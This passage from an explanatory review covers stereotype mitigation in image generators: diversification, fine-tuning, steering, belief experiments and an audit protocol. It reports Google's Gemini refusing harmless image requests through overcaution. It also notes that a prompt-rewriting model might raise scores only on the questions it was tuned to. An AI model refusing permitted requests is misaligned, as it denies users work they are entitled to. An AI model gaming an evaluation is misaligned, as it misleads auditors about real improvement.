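H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally common. The intensity is 0 in that case and 1 if every picture has the same label. When Kolli and colleagues pooled all occupations, the intensity rose from 0.452 without a scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes. When they calculated it for each occupation and then averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

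A simplified example shows how images of each occupation can become more varied while the occupations become more alike. Imagine that clothing has three possible labels, every baker wears an apron and every welder wears overalls. The intensity is 1 for each occupation and 0.37 for the two combined. If an unrelated scene puts 80% of both groups in T-shirts, the intensity falls to 0.54 for each occupation but rises to 0.42 for the two combined. A fix for national stereotypes could likewise make nations look more alike by dressing everyone in the same business suit, so an auditor should calculate variety within each nation as well as across all of them.

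Kolli and colleagues point out that a high-intensity link isn't necessarily harmful, since welders, for example, need gloves. Their study covers occupations, not nationalities, but the images of Mexicans wearing sombreros to work in Ghosh and colleagues' audit fit the same pattern.

Kolli and colleagues report that 93.3% of the links between an occupation and a label did not change significantly when they reworded the prompts. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the average label appeared in only about 1% of the pictures, and a statistical test can rarely detect a change in something so uncommon.

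### Automatic diversification

Some systems add a race or gender at random when the user has not specified one. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) built such a system with GPT-4. It checks whether the prompt mentions a profession and whether the prompt gives the person's gender, race or nationality. It then fills in whatever is missing before passing the prompt to the generator. This greatly reduced the imbalance of race and gender in the pictures.

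*DebiasPI* (2025) lets the user set a target for a whole series of pictures, such as equal shares of each race. A newspaper editor could use it to get pictures of a varied group of athletes. The method fails if the generator can't draw a certain skin tone well, or if the classifier that checks the pictures misreads them. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) adds details from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, including non-Western cultural cues. Such cues may help when the prompt is "a teacher", but adding them to "an Egyptian teacher" could again produce a pharaoh's headcloth.

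Diversification changes the demographic mix of the people pictured. It can make half of all pictured engineers women, but it does not stop the generator from making the women look less competent than the men. It also has little effect on prompts that name a nationality. If GPT-4 recognises "Dutch" as a nationality, it adds no race to the prompt, and the generator draws a Dutch person as it usually would.

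Without such a check, diversification can contradict the prompt. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the senior vice president responsible gave two causes for the feature's failures. Google had tuned it to show a range of people without accounting for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

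Raghavan defended the original aim, writing that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. He added that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and that pictures of a particular historical setting should be accurate. Google admitted that some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. It did not explain how it had tuned the feature, so we can't tell from its statement whether the error came from rewritten prompts, training or both.

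An audit that counted faces only for prompts like "football players" would have missed both faults. The auditor also has to count refusals and include prompts for which diversity would be wrong.

### Fine-tuning the generator

Fine-tuning means training a finished generator further on selected pictures. It can change associations the generator learned earlier, but the developer needs access to the model and suitable pictures.

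AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL in two ways. For the first, SDXL-Inc, they used the original model to generate pictures of 21 professions for each combination of six races and two genders. They then trained 12 variants on these pictures, one for each combination, such as Asian women. When a user enters a prompt, the system picks a variant at random, weighted by the share of each group the user wants.

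White people appeared in 47% of the original model's 10,000 pictures of "a person", and Asians in 3%. In SDXL-Inc's pictures, the races were almost equally common. The method also worked for 11 professions and eight attributes, such as "intelligent" and "poor", that the researchers had left out of the training. Firefighter was one of those professions. None of the original model's 10,000 pictures of firefighters showed a woman, while SDXL-Inc's showed close to equal numbers of women and men.

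This is good evidence about composition. But the original model generated the training pictures, so any stereotypes in how it portrays Asian women could carry over to the variant for Asian women. AlDahoul and colleagues did not measure warmth or competence, so the competence gap in the Dutch example could have remained.

For the second model, SDXL-Div, the researchers used real photographs from Flickr to make generated people of the same race look less alike. The average cosine similarity between same-race faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latin Americans. The original model had drawn nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and brown skin, and SDXL-Div's examples are visibly more varied. Because the similarity measure uses only faces, it could miss that men with different faces are all wearing the same robe.

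Balancing the original training data might not have been enough to balance the generated pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues examined 88,714 faces from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion and found equal numbers of men and women, but the generator drew men in 65% of its pictures of "a person". They examined only a filtered part of the collection, so the figures don't prove that the model created the imbalance.

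### Steering while the picture forms

Steering changes the vectors used for a particular picture without changing the trained model. *FairImagen* (2025) adjusts the prompt's vector to weaken its links with gender and race. This made the output more balanced but moderately reduced picture quality and fidelity to the prompt. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) keep adjusting the text vectors while the picture forms. They report fairer results than earlier training-free methods, with competitive picture quality.

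Pictures of several people create another problem, because a developer could balance gender across a hundred office scenes by making fifty of them all male and fifty all female. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) found that applying one correction to the whole scene improved the overall balance but in some cases made the people within each picture more alike than they were without any correction.

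The solution uses the generator's attention maps, which show which areas of the picture correspond to which words. At one step of the drawing process, the program uses the maps to outline each person, then steers each outlined area in a different direction for the remaining steps. In tests with FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, this produced much more variety within pictures and kept the quality close to the original.

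These methods steer race and gender. A developer could try to steer competence too, but would need a direction that represents competence. If that direction came from CLIP, steering along it might just add smiles, since smiling affects CLIP's competence scores. CLIP's scores might then no longer show the portrayal gap, even though human raters still saw it.

### Does a better score mean less harm?

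*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* notes that people who never use an image generator still see generated pictures in advertisements and presentations. Mitigation could reduce harm by changing what these viewers believe, and several experiments have tested whether pictures change beliefs.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their plans beforehand. In each, American participants looked at six pictures and then estimated a percentage. In one, they estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards after seeing pictures of such men from either the original Stable Diffusion XL, where all the men were bearded, or SDXL-Div, where their facial hair varied. Another was the same but with women and head coverings, and the remaining two concerned the race and gender of people in various professions.

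In all four experiments, participants who saw the more varied pictures gave less stereotypical estimates than people who saw no pictures. The stereotypical pictures made the estimates more stereotypical in three experiments and had no significant effect in the one on race in professions. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no difference.

The participants answered immediately after seeing the pictures, and those in the beard experiment had just described the facial hair of six men. Their answers may show only that people use the latest examples they have seen. AlDahoul and colleagues also treat a lower estimate as less biased without comparing it with a real figure. The varied pictures of chefs showed one white person in six, well below the white share of the American population, so they could lead participants to estimate too low.

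*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) looked for a less direct effect. The researchers showed 1,881 Americans pictures of 12 occupations in what seemed to be a test of a new image generator. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many women and men each participant saw. Participants then took an Implicit Association Test that measured whether they linked brilliance with men more than with women. The table gives the average scores, with higher scores meaning a stronger link between brilliance and men.

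| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four match it | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not increase the bias. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype reduced it in the first study. In the second, the reduction was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only in comparison with people who had seen no pictures, and in the third there was no reduction. Averaging the three comparisons with participants who saw only objects gives an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. In the two studies that measured people's stated beliefs about gender and brilliance, the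 pictures did not change those beliefs.

An even split of women and men, which many mitigation methods aim for, had no measurable effect in either study that tested it. Developers therefore can't cite these results as evidence that an even split reduces prejudice. One short session also can't show what years of stereotypical pictures would do. An even split can still be worthwhile, because women may reasonably object to a generator that never draws them as physicists, whatever its effect on other viewers.

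Sim and colleagues asked participants in the third study which policy an image generator should follow. Accurate shares of women and men were the most popular choice (44%), followed by equal shares (32.4%). Only 4% preferred pictures that contradict the stereotype, which were the only kind that reduced implicit bias in any of the studies.

In *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied what people choose from the pictures a generator offers. They made 1,110 images with ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. The generators offered many stereotypical pictures, and people were more likely to pick one when more of the options were stereotypical. People's existing biases also affected their choices.

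After being told about the stereotypes, participants chose fewer of those they considered harmful but kept choosing those that seemed harmless. A warning label might therefore stop someone from picking a picture of a poor Ethiopian but not one of a Mexican in a sombrero. Offering fewer stereotypical pictures reduced biased choices, which supports fixing the generator instead of relying on users to correct it.

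All these experiments concern gender or race in the United States. The two on Middle Eastern people come closest to national stereotypes, but they measured beliefs about beards and head coverings, not warmth or competence. Researchers could show people pictures of Italians and Germans generated before and after a fix, then give them Fiske and colleagues' questionnaire about the two nations. Repeating the questionnaire a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

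### A protocol for before and after

The auditor should choose the instrument before seeing the fix and use the same items, instructions and scoring for both versions. If the developer used that instrument to build the fix, the auditor needs a second one. A language model that rewrites prompts to satisfy 12 questions may improve results on those questions but not on anything else. Warmth and competence ratings from people would be a useful check on Barve and colleagues' index, as long as the rewritten prompts contained no words from the scale.

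The prompts should include some that the developer never used. AlDahoul and colleagues, for example, kept 11 professions out of the training. An auditor studying nations could hold back whole nations as well as activities, because a fix tuned on Mexicans and Indians might not reduce stereotypes of Romanians. *FairFlow* (2026) also uses complex scenes, to check whether the fix still works when the prompt contains many details, and ordinary captions unrelated to stereotypes, to check whether it damages other pictures. Given the Gemini case, the auditor could add historical scenes and prompts that explicitly name a group.

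The auditor should give both versions the same prompts in the same week, if the old version is still available. Otherwise they have to use saved pictures and can't rule out that the company changed something else in the meantime.

The raters should be people who did not help develop the fix or rate the pictures in the first audit. They should see pictures from both versions in random order, without knowing which version made each one. If one panel rated the old pictures and a stricter panel rated the new ones, their different standards could hide an improvement.

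The main result for portrayal is the change in the gap between the groups. Measuring it takes more pictures than measuring a single gap, because it combines four averages instead of two. For an 80% chance of detecting a change c, the usual rule of thumb becomes:

pictures per group and version = 32 s² / c²

Here s is again the standard deviation of the ratings between pictures. If s is 1 and the auditor wants to detect a fall in the gap from 0.8 to 0.4, they need 200 pictures of each group from each version. In the example at the start of this section, group B made up only 10% of the original pictures, so the auditor would have to generate about 2,000 to get 200 of them. Raters can skip most of the pictures of group A, as long as the auditor chooses which ones to rate at random.

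The auditor should report composition separately, along with the variety within each group. Average similarity between faces is one measure, but clothes, ages and settings need their own checks. For pictures of several people, the auditor should also measure variety within each picture, since steering can balance a whole set while making each scene more uniform.

More varied pictures are only an improvement if they still show what the user asked for. Raters who know the prompt can check this after the blind ratings, and those checking cultural details should know the country. Automatic scores may not be enough. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which tested generators on six countries, found that repeated editing can make pictures less faithful to a culture without standard metrics detecting the decline. The auditor should also count refusals and failed pictures, because a generator that stops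 drawing Bangladeshis could otherwise appear to have improved.
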